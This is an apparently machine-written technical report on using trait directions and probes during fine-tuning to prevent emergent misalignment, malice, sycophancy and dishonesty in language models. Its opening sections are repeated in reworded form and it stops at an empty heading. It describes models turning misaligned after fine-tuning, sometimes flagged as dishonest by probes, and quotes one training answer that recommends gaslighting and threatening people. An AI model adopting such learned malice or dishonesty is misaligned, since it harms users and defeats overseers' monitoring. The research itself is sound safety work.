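# Steering a language model's internal representations during fine-tuning with a direction found by a probe

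## Residual directions, probes and the ways they enter training

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to teach it a skill, a subject or a style. The model often learns more from these examples than the developer intended. For example, a model trained on fluent but reckless medical answers can become reckless as well as fluent. In work mostly from 2025 and 2026, researchers try to control this by finding a direction in the model's internal activations that tracks the unwanted trait, such as sycophancy, malice or dishonesty. They use that direction during fine-tuning, aiming for a finished model that lacks the trait and needs no correction afterwards.

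### The residual stream and what a probe measures in it

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position a residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back, so the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all layers so far. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the open-weight model studied in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), the stream is 5,120 numbers wide and runs through 48 layers. In this report, an activation, usually written h, is the value of the stream at one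 layer and one token position.

Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so whatever enters the stream persists until a later layer cancels it, and an experimenter can add a vector between two layers just as a layer would. Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream has no privileged axes, so rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that connect to it, would not change the model's behavior. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a trait such as sycophancy to correspond to a single coordinate. It makes more sense to look for a direction, which is a weighted mixture of all the coordinates. That a trait lies along one direction is a working hypothesis, and some researchers, including Nadaf, use a subspace of several directions instead.

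A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation h and returns a score for some property. A linear probe computes z = w·h + b, where w is a vector of learned weights, b is a learned number, and the dot product w·h multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and sums the results. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which trains models on such scores, a positive z marks a token as harmful or dishonest. For harmfulness, the researchers fitted the probes on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers and gave every token the label of the answer it came from. These labels are crude because a harmful answer contains many harmless tokens. The researchers also tried probes with curved boundaries, and groups of 16 probes at one layer.

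For example, if h = (2, 1), w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1, then w·h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 and z = 2 − 1 = 1, so the probe flags the token.

In this example w has length 1, so it can also serve as the trait direction v. In practice, the direction comes either from a probe's weights or from a difference between mean activations. The activation h extends v·h = 2 units along v. Multiplying v by 2 gives the projection of h onto v, (1.2, 1.6), which is the part of the activation that lies along the trait direction. Subtracting this projection from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. To remove a subspace of several directions, we collect perpendicular unit vectors that span it as the columns of a matrix Q and compute h − QQᵀh, which subtracts the projections onto all of them at once.

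### Loss, gradient and low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make the example answers more probable. The model assigns a probability to each token of an answer given the tokens before it, and the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.05 adds 3.0.

The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the opposite way. The same calculation gives a gradient with respect to an activation, although training changes activations only by changing the weights that produce them. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) use this gradient to examine how a batch of training data would affect a trait. They take the cosine between the trait direction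 and the direction in which gradient descent would move the activation. If the cosine is positive, the training signal is amplifying, meaning it would move the activation further towards the trait; if it is negative, the signal is attenuating.

Most of the experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead of retraining all the weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method as a substitute for full fine-tuning that takes fewer resources. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it, so that for an input x the output is W₀x + BAx, with a constant scaling factor on the added term. The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 26.2 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 32 adjusts about 328,000. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original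 when training begins. After training, one can merge BA into W₀ and run the model without extra computation. If a model picks up an unwanted trait during LoRA training, the weight changes responsible are in A and B, because the original weights are frozen.

### What the data teach besides the skill

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, set up about the simplest version of the problem. They took short mathematics questions, rewrote the answers in Spanish, all in capital letters, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the result. The model learned both habits and kept them on ordinary chat prompts unrelated to mathematics. Suppose the developer wants the capitals but not the Spanish. Every example contains both, so filtering out the Spanish examples would leave no training data. The developer could have another model rewrite the answers in English, or mix in extra English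 data, but that takes money and requires knowing in advance what to change. Another option is to intervene on the model's activations during training.

A method succeeds only if it prevents the unwanted trait and still lets the model learn the wanted one. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inoculation Adapters* that setting the learning rate to zero would prevent any bad trait perfectly, since the model would learn nothing. They therefore build training sets in which a trait to keep and a trait to avoid appear together. One example is dangerous advice on extreme sports translated into French, from which the model should learn to answer in French without becoming harmful. Both traits must generalise beyond the training topic, because otherwise a method that weakens all generalisation would look better than it is.

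Most of this research is concerned with emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Nadaf notes that the effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone cannot explain it. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) define emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes on prompts and content outside the training domain, and that is not just lost capability. They trained 8 open-weight models on 13 datasets, with one run for each pair. The average shift in misalignment per model ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, on a scale where 1 is the worst attainable, so a method that seems to prevent emergent misalignment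 in one model may have had little to prevent.

### Adding the direction, projecting it out, penalising the score

A trait direction can enter training in the forward pass, where it alters the activations that later layers receive, or in the loss. Preventative steering and concept ablation fine-tuning alter the forward pass, by adding the direction and by projecting it out respectively. Probe-guided fine-tuning alters the loss. For the activation (2, 1) and the probe above, the first training step looks like this:

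| Method | What later layers receive | Component along v | Added to the loss | At deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | (2, 1) | 2 | nothing | no change |
| Adding the direction, coefficient 2 | (3.2, 2.6) | 4 | nothing | vector left out |
| Projecting the direction out | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | nothing | projection left out |
| Penalising the probe's score | (2, 1) | 2 | a penalty of 2 | no change |

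Chen and colleagues introduced preventative steering in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The method adds εv to the activation h during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. The developer chooses the steering coefficient ε. Grant and colleagues do this at a single layer and at every token position. The added vector points towards the unwanted trait, so a developer who fears that the data will make a model malicious pushes its activations towards malice throughout training.

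A toy loss shows why adding the direction v during fine-tuning can weaken the trait. Let s be the component along v, with a starting value of 2, and let the loss be ½(s − 3)². The examples fit best at s = 3 because they show more of the trait than the model does at the start. Ordinary fine-tuning raises s from 2 to 3, and the model acquires the trait. If 2v is added during training, the later layers initially receive 4, so gradient descent lowers the model's own contribution to 1, which brings the total to 3. When the vector is removed, s is 1, lower than where it began. Subtracting 2v during training has the opposite effect, although it sounds safer. The later layers initially receive 0, so training raises the model's own contribution to 5, and s is 5 once the subtraction stops.

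Grant and colleagues explain the effect in real models in much the same way. Past a certain coefficient, the vector adds more activation along v than is needed to fit the data, so training shifts the model in the opposite direction. They also find that this shift along v accounts for only part of the protection. The toy model is therefore useful for getting the sign right, but I would not rely on it for much else.

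## Residual directions, probes and the ways they enter training

Fine-tuning trains an already trained language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to give it a skill, a subject or a style. The examples often contain traits the developer did not mean to teach. For example, a model trained on fluent but reckless medical answers can become both fluent and reckless. Researchers, mostly in 2025 and 2026, have tried to control this by finding a direction in the model's internal activations that tracks the unwanted trait, such as sycophancy, malice or dishonesty. They use that direction during fine-tuning so that the finished model will lack the trait and need no correction afterwards.

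### The residual stream and what a probe measures in it

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector as a residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back, so the stream at each token position is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all layers so far. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, whose residual stream is 5,120 numbers wide and runs through 48 layers. An activation, written h, is the value of the stream at one layer and one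 token position.

Layers add to the residual stream without overwriting it, so whatever enters the stream persists until a later layer cancels it, and an experimenter can add a vector between two layers just as a layer would. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream has no privileged axes, because rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that connect to it, would not change the model's behavior. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a trait such as sycophancy to sit in a single coordinate, and it makes more sense to look for a direction, which is a weighted mixture of all the coordinates. The idea that a trait lies along one direction is a working hypothesis, and some researchers, including Nadaf, use a subspace of several directions instead.

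A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation and returns a score for some property. A linear probe computes z = w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is a vector of learned weights, and b is a learned number. The dot product w·h multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses such scores to train models, and counts a token as harmful or dishonest when z is positive. For harmfulness, the researchers fitted the probes on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers and gave every token the label of the answer it came from. This labeling is crude because a harmful answer contains many harmless tokens. They also tried probes with curved boundaries and groups of 16 probes at one layer.

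For example, if h = (2, 1), w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1, then w·h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 and z = 2 − 1 = 1, so the probe flags the token.

The w in this example has length 1, so it can also serve as the trait direction v. (In practice, the direction comes either from a probe's weights or from a difference between mean activations.) The activation h extends v·h = 2 units along v, so its projection onto v is 2v = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting this projection from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. To remove a subspace of several directions, one computes h − QQᵀh, where the columns of the matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace.

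### Loss, gradient and low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make the example answers more probable. The model assigns a probability to each token of an answer given the tokens before it, and the loss is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A token with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.05 contributes 3.0.

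The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The same calculation gives a gradient with respect to an activation, although training changes activations only by changing the weights that produce them. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) uses this gradient to estimate how a batch of training data would affect a trait. It takes the cosine between the trait direction and the direction in which gradient descent would move the activation. The training signal is amplifying if the cosine is positive, meaning it would move the activation further towards the trait, and attenuating if the cosine is negative, meaning it would move the activation away.

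Many of the experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* as a substitute for full fine-tuning that takes fewer computing resources. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it, so that for an input x the output is W₀x + BAx, with a constant scaling factor on the added term. The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 26.2 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 32 adjusts about 328,000. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original when training begins. Merging BA into W₀ after training lets the model run as fast as before. If a model picks up an unwanted trait during LoRA training, the change responsible is in A and B, because training changes no other weights.

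### What the data teach besides the skill

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) studied one of the simplest versions of the problem. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short mathematics questions whose answers they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits and kept them on chat prompts unrelated to mathematics. If a developer wanted the capitals but not the Spanish, removing the Spanish examples would leave no data, because every example contains both. The developer could have another model rewrite the answers in English, or mix in extra English data, if they could pay for it and knew in advance what to rewrite. They could also intervene on the model's activations during training.

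A successful method must prevent the unwanted trait while still letting the model learn the wanted one. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Inoculation Adapters* that setting the learning rate to zero would prevent any bad trait perfectly, since the model would learn nothing. They therefore build training sets in which a trait to keep and a trait to avoid appear together. One set consists of dangerous advice on extreme sports, translated into French. The model should learn to answer in French without becoming harmful. Both traits must spread beyond the training topic, because otherwise a method that weakens all generalisation would look better than it is.

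Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Nadaf notes that the effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone cannot explain it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes on prompts and content outside the training domain, and that is not just lost capability. It reports training each of 8 open-weight models separately on each of 13 datasets. The average shift per model ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, on a scale where 1 is the worst attainable, so a method may seem to prevent emergent misalignment only because the model it was tested on develops little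 of it.

### Adding the direction, projecting it out, penalising the score

A trait direction can enter training through the forward pass, where it alters the activations that later layers receive, or through the loss. Preventative steering adds the direction in the forward pass. Concept ablation fine-tuning projects it out there. Probe-guided fine-tuning leaves the forward pass alone and makes a high probe score costly. For the activation (2, 1) and the probe above, training starts out like this:

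| Method | What later layers receive | Component along v | Added to the loss | At deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | (2, 1) | 2 | nothing | no change |
| Adding the direction, coefficient 2 | (3.2, 2.6) | 4 | nothing | vector left out |
| Projecting the direction out | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | nothing | projection left out |
| Penalising the probe's score | (2, 1) | 2 | a penalty of 2 | no change |

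Chen and colleagues introduced preventative steering in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The method replaces h with h + εv during fine-tuning, where the developer chooses the steering coefficient ε, and drops the added term afterwards. Grant and colleagues do this at a single layer and at every token position. Counterintuitively, the added vector points towards the unwanted trait, so a developer who fears that the data will make a model malicious pushes its activations towards malice throughout fine-tuning.

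A toy loss shows how adding a trait's direction v during fine-tuning can work against the trait. Let s be the component along v, and suppose that the model starts at s = 2 but the examples, which show more of the trait, fit best at s = 3. Let the loss be ½(s − 3)². Ordinary fine-tuning raises s from 2 to 3, and the model acquires the trait. If 2v is added during training, the later layers initially receive 4, so gradient descent lowers the model's own contribution to 1, which brings the total to 3. Removing the vector then leaves the model at 1, lower than where it began. Subtracting 2v during training has the opposite effect. The later layers initially receive 0, so training raises the model's own contribution to 5, and the model stays at 5 when the vector is removed.

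Grant and colleagues give much the same explanation for real models. Once the coefficient is large enough, the vector adds more activation along v than the data require, so training pushes the model the opposite way. They also find that this push accounts for only part of the protection, so the toy model is useful for predicting the sign of the push but little else.

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, also in 2025. It subtracts the projection at chosen layers throughout training but not at deployment. Riché and colleagues, who reimplemented the method, make the projection part of the model's own computation, so on the backward pass the gradient that reaches the earlier layers has no component along v either. In the toy, the loss stays at 4.5 because no signal along v reaches the weights that could lower it. The adapter can learn from the examples only through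 other directions. When the developer stops subtracting the projection, s returns to roughly 2, apart from any effect of the adapter's other changes. Preventative steering, by contrast, took the toy model below its starting point.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses the penalty max(0, 1 + z), averaged over tokens. The penalty is 2 when z = 1 and zero when z is −1 or lower. Its gradient with respect to h is w, so gradient descent pushes the activation back along the trait direction. A step of 0.5 takes (2, 1) to (1.7, 0.6) and lowers the penalty to 1.5. With the penalty added to the toy loss at a weight of 2, s settles at 1, as it did under steering with a coefficient of 2. However, the penalised model fits the examples worse than the steered model, which fits them exactly while the vector is present because the vector makes up the difference.

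That paper avoids the conflict between examples and penalty. Its models train on answers they generate themselves, the probe supplies the only alignment signal, and another loss term keeps the model's outputs on benign text close to those of the original. The developer can keep the probe fixed (a frozen probe) or refit it as the model changes (an updated probe). In either case, the penalty constrains only which side of a boundary the activations lie on. For example, neither (3, −4) nor (0.8, −0.6) is penalized, but a model might behave quite differently at the two points.

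### Steering at inference, and the same idea with a prompt

Inference-time steering adds or subtracts a direction while the finished model generates text. The weights never change, so the intervention has to run at every token, and the trait returns when it stops. As expected, subtracting 2v from (2, 1) lowers the trait component to 0, and adding v raises it. Nadaf injected a persona subspace into a model that had never undergone the harmful fine-tuning, and the share of misaligned answers rose with the dose, to 45.4%. Applying the same operation, h + εv, during training can instead weaken the trait in the deployed model, if the weights adapt to the vector and the developer then removes it. The training methods produce an ordinary set of weights that needs no intervention at deployment.

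Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues (2025) introduced inoculation prompting, which fine-tunes a model with a prompt that asks for the unwanted trait and leaves the prompt out at deployment. For example, after GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on capitalised Spanish answers with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", it replied to ordinary prompts in English, still often in capitals.

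## Finding the direction and testing it before training

Inoculation prompting needs only a sentence that names the trait, but methods that act on activations need a vector, which the developer must extract from the model before fine-tuning. For preventative steering, the vector is usually the difference between two mean activations, while probe-guided fine-tuning requires a fitted classifier. The two approaches can give nearly the same vector or very different ones, and a vector that detects a trait well may have little effect on that trait when used for steering.

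### Subtracting two mean activations

Grant and colleagues use the method that Chen and colleagues published with preventative steering. For the trait "evil", they start with questions that give a malicious model a chance to show malice. The model answers each question twice, once under the system prompt "You are an evil assistant." plus one of five more specific instructions, and once under "You are a helpful assistant." Another model scores both answers for malice from 0 to 100. Grant and colleagues keep a pair only if the evil answer scores at least 50 and the helpful one scores below 50. Without this filter, a polite refusal to act evil would count as an evil answer and bring the means of the two groups closer together.

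For each answer they kept, they average the activations at every layer over the tokens of the response, leaving out the prompt. They then average over answers and subtract:

v = (mean activation of on-trait answers) − (mean activation of neutral answers)

Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, so much of what the question's topic contributes cancels out.

Suppose two on-trait answers have average activations (9, 5) and (−1, 5), and two neutral answers have (6, 1) and (−4, 1). The means are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so their difference is v = (3, 4). Dividing v by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), the same unit vector as in the earlier examples. Grant and colleagues leave their vector at its original length, so their default coefficient of 2 adds twice the gap between the means. Here it would add (6, 8), five times what it would add with the unit vector. Coefficients from different papers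 are therefore hard to compare without knowing the length of each vector.

The choice of extraction prompts also matters, because "sycophancy" covers several behaviours. Researchers tested this by fine-tuning Gemma 2B Instruct on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user proposes a correct answer and the model confirms it. They then checked whether the model would also confirm wrong answers. Preventative steering almost completely stopped it from doing so when the vector came from in-distribution prompts (those close to the training task). With a vector from out-of-distribution prompts, steering did worse than inoculation prompting. Perhaps agreeing with a wrong answer and flattering someone's essay lie along partly different directions, so a vector for one captures only part of the other. This is a single result on a small model, but it suggests that extraction prompts should resemble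 the fine-tuning data.

### Fitting a probe instead

A probe can use the same kind of labelled answers, but its vector is fitted to separate them as well as possible. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses a hinge loss for this, max(0, 1 − yz), where z is the probe's score for a token and y is +1 for harmful and −1 for benign. For a harmful token, the loss is 0 at z = 1.5, 0.8 at z = 0.2, and 2 at z = −1, which is on the wrong side of the boundary. Once a token is on the correct side with a score of at least 1 in magnitude, moving it further from the boundary doesn't reduce the loss. Before fitting, the researchers divide each layer's activations by their typical length to keep the scores on a manageable scale.

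Every token gets the label of its whole answer, so the probe is in effect trained to detect tokens from harmful answers, including tokens that are harmless on their own.

When the researchers fit a group of 16 probes, a benign token must score low on all 16, but a harmful token needs a high score from only one probe, which the fitting procedure assigns to it. Different probes can therefore cover different kinds of harm. This works for a penalty but is awkward for steering, because it leaves 16 vectors and no obvious one to add. A probe with a curved boundary has no fixed direction, because the direction in which its score rises fastest depends on the activation.

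As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, the mean difference depends only on the centres of the two classes, whereas a fitted probe uses all the training activations. For example, in the four answers above, the first coordinate varies widely within each class, but the second is always 5 for on-trait answers and 1 for neutral ones. The probe z = 0.5h₂ − 1.5, where h₂ is the second coordinate, gives the on-trait answers a score of 1 and the neutral ones −1, so its hinge loss is zero. Its direction is (0, 1), which has a cosine of 0.8 with the mean difference.

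Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, connect the two kinds of direction with a single formula:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean difference, I is the identity matrix, and Σ is the within-class covariance, which measures how widely examples of the same class vary in each direction. The probe gives little weight to noisy directions when λ is small, and points nearly along the mean difference when λ is large. In the example, the within-class variance is 25 for the first coordinate and 0 for the second. Setting λ = 1 gives (3/26, 4), or about (0.12, 4), which points almost entirely along the second coordinate.

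The two directions differ most when the classes overlap. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares mean differences with probes from logistic regression, another standard way of fitting a linear classifier. For compassion, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest activations were harder to separate. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports a much larger gap in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with cosines of 0.01 to 0.09 between probes for the values that a text emphasises and the matching contrast directions.

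### Checking that the direction detects the trait

The usual measure of detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen on-trait example scores higher than a randomly chosen neutral one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Along the mean difference (0.6, 0.8), the on-trait answers in the example score 9.4 and 3.4, and the neutral ones score 4.4 and −1.6. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 1 for the probe, which orders all four correctly.

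The developer should compute AUROC on held-out answers that weren't used to find the direction, because a linear probe with 5,120 coordinates can usually separate 1,000 activations perfectly even if their labels are random. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the best held-out AUROC before fine-tuning was 0.88 and 0.89 for harmfulness in two models, and 0.99 for dishonesty in Qwen3-14B. Those held-out answers came from the same datasets as the fitting data, and a probe that detects one kind of lie almost perfectly can do much worse on another. On MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their stated beliefs, the AUROC for dishonesty fell to 0.73.

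### Checking that it causes the trait

A high AUROC shows that the direction correlates with the trait, but moving an activation along it may not change what the model does. For preventative steering, developers typically pick vectors that induce the trait. They can test this directly by adding the vector to the model before fine-tuning and judging its answers at several coefficients. Trait expression should rise with the coefficient while the answers stay coherent.

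Subtracting the vector is a weaker test if the model rarely shows the trait before steering. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) subtracted sycophancy and hallucination vectors from three original models. Trait expression ended below 6%, but it had started at only 4 to 34%. For hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, coherence also dropped to 40% at the highest coefficient, so a low trait score there may partly reflect incoherent answers.

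Sadeghi and Becker tested detection and steering along their whole range of directions, in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. A stronger push has larger effects of every kind, so they compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference for sentiment, but only 21 to 64% as strongly for truthfulness.

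The toy example suggests why. On-trait answers differ from neutral ones by 3 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second. The probe gives the first coordinate no weight because it is noisy, so a push along the probe's direction reproduces only the difference in the second. Sadeghi and Becker could predict roughly where steering would work best by assuming that only the component of the push along the mean difference affects behaviour. On that assumption, a push along the toy probe's direction, which has a cosine of 0.8 with the mean difference, would have 80% of the effect of a push of the same size along the mean difference itself.

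In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the more discriminative direction was often the worse one to steer along. This counts against a suggestion in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* that logistic regression may be the better choice when the classes overlap, because it finds the more discriminative direction. That is still a good reason to use logistic regression for detection. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) offers a partial remedy for developers who want to steer with a probe anyway. It restricts the probe to directions in which changing the activation has a large effect downstream. Median classification accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, and the restricted probes often steered about as well as mean differences.

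Any steering test also needs a control, because pushing a model hard in an arbitrary direction can change its answers. The standard control is a random vector of equal norm (length). Sadeghi and Becker's work on abstention shows why it is needed, although they matched the random vector by how much it disturbed neutral text instead of by its norm. Steering towards "unknown" raised three models' abstention rates by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points on questions they had been answering wrongly and inconsistently. The random direction raised them by 7, 9 and 1 points.

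Sometimes steering with the probe's direction works no better than steering with a random one. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) steers with a probe trained to detect whether an error carries forward through a model's written reasoning. The error rates under the probe's direction and under a random direction overlapped across the whole range of strengths. Neither direction had a visible effect, so the steering may have been too weak. Showing that some other direction works at the same strength would help rule that out.

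Grant and colleagues also ran the control during training. When they replaced the "evil" vector with a random one of equal norm, the model still acquired 98% of the trait expression that it acquired with no defence. With a sycophancy vector rescaled to the same norm, it acquired 95%. The protection therefore depends on the vector's direction, and a developer can check much of that beforehand by steering. Steering the model before fine-tuning does not account for the fine-tuning data, so Grant and colleagues also measure the gradient cosine.

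### A mean difference that detects but does not control

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found that steering with the mean difference can backfire. They gave Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google model, 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. The mean difference between the activations at the end of the two kinds of prompt separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000. But pushing the model towards "this is fake" made it refuse less often and make up more answers, when one would expect it to become more cautious.

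Galeone and colleagues built another direction from the model's output weights for refusal words. Its cosine with the mean difference was −0.06, close to what chance would give in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The model evidently represents whether an entity is fake along a different direction from the one that produces a refusal.

As a contrasting case, they looked at whether the model wraps JSON, a data format, in code markers. A single vector from the output weights detected this habit, and adding it removed the markers from every answer. None of 100 random directions of equal norm did so. The samples are small (32 arithmetic questions for the format test), but the effect was either complete or absent.

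One likely reason for the failure is that Galeone and colleagues contrasted two kinds of question, whereas the persona recipe contrasts answers that show the trait with answers that do not. Contrasting behaviours seems more likely to give a direction that controls behaviour, but the developer still has to test the direction by adding the vector and checking its effect. Comparing angles cannot replace this test, because Galeone and colleagues found that separately built directions for detecting and controlling had near-chance cosines even for the format habit, which is easy to steer.

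### Choosing the layer and the token position

The subtraction gives one vector per layer, and the developer usually steers at only one layer. Detection scores do not narrow the choice much, because probes at many layers perform about equally well. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, trained probes to detect whether a model's reasoning shows that it suspects it is being tested. Accuracy was similar across the later layers, so they chose the layer by how strongly steering there changed the behaviour, which led them to the final part of the network. They steered by editing weights rather than adding a vector, so the final layers may not be the best place to add one.

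Grant and colleagues steer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at layer 20 of 28 for every trait, and other models at the same relative depth. Tang and colleagues let the layer vary with the trait:

| Model | Number of layers | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 20 | 16 | earlier steering research |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 16 | 16 | earlier steering research |
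| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48 | 34 | 27 | scaled from the 7B model |

The earlier research did not cover the 14B model, so Tang and colleagues scaled the 7B layers by depth. Layers 20 and 16 of 28 became roughly layers 34 and 27 of 48. They did not search for the best layer, and they acknowledge that a poor choice may explain part of their 14B results. If preventative steering looks weaker in the 14B model, the cause could be the choice of layer rather than the model's size.

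Token position can matter as much as the layer. Abdelnabi and Salem's probes on the reasoning model QwQ-32B were about 71% accurate at the last token of the input and 85% at the token that ends the reasoning. They reached 92% at the last token of the passage that revealed the suspicion, and 95% when averaging over the whole passage. The persona recipe also averages over the response, which suits a trait like malice that runs through an entire answer. Sadeghi and Becker classified finished texts and did better with the last token than with the maximum over all tokens. For preventative steering, Grant and colleagues leave the prompt out when they extract the vector, but add it at every token position during training, including those in the prompt.

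## Adding the direction during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards

Preventative steering, the method of Chen and colleagues, adds a fixed vector to the model's activations at every forward pass during fine-tuning and removes it when training ends. The examples, loss and optimiser are otherwise the same as in an ordinary fine-tuning run. Grant and colleagues have measured the method in more detail, mostly with the original settings.

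### The recipe

Once the developer has a trait vector v and has chosen a layer, they attach a hook (a small function that runs each time the layer produces its output). At every token position, the hook replaces the activation h with

h + εv

and passes the sum to the next layer. Both ε and v stay fixed throughout, so training cannot shrink the vector and can only adjust the weights on either side of it. Because εv is a constant, the gradient passes back through the addition unchanged, and the layers before the hook go on learning.

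Grant and colleagues add the vector at the output of layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The LoRA adapters in the first 20 of the model's 28 layers therefore affect the activation before the vector is added, while those in the last eight learn to work with the sum. The adapters are applied to all the linear weight matrices in every layer. They have rank 64 and an alpha of 128, so their output is doubled. Grant and colleagues train for three passes over 4,681 examples, in batches of 32 and with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. They compute the usual next-token loss on both the questions and the answers, though restricting it to the answers barely changed the result. A run takes about 15 minutes on one NVIDIA H100 GPU.

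When training ends, the developer removes the hook and keeps the adapters. The developer then has to evaluate the model without the vector, because the deployed model will run without it.

Most of the measurements concern malice. In one training example, a user asks how to help someone become more open to different perspectives, and the answer recommends gaslighting them, isolating them from opposing points of view and threatening them when they resist. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote these answers itself when prompted for evil ones, and a filter kept the worst. After fine-tuning, the model answers 20 new questions ten times each, and a judge model (GPT-4.1-mini) scores every answer for malice from 0 to 100. When a second judge rescored the answers, the absolute scores moved by several points but the ranking of the methods held, so differences between conditions are more reliable than the absolute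 scores.

This method can fail at the step of finding the vector. Grant and colleagues tried to get a vector for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, by collecting 1,000 of its answers under the evil persona prompts. The judge counted none of them as evil, and nearly all were refusals. The resulting vector separated refusing from answering, and adding it during fine-tuning gave no protection. The researchers then fed another model's evil answers to Qwen3-4B and averaged the activations. Adding this new vector made the original model malicious, and adding it during fine-tuning gave protection.

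It is a good sign if a vector induces the trait when added to the original model, but this apparently isn't required for the vector to work during fine-tuning. Adding a "pirate" vector to the same model before fine-tuning, at a coefficient of 3, produced almost no pirate speech (a score of 0.1 out of 100). Yet adding it at the same coefficient during fine-tuning reduced the pirate speech the model learned from 95.2 to 2.5. If a vector has no visible effect on the original model, a developer should be suspicious of it but might still try it in fine-tuning.

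### Choosing the coefficient

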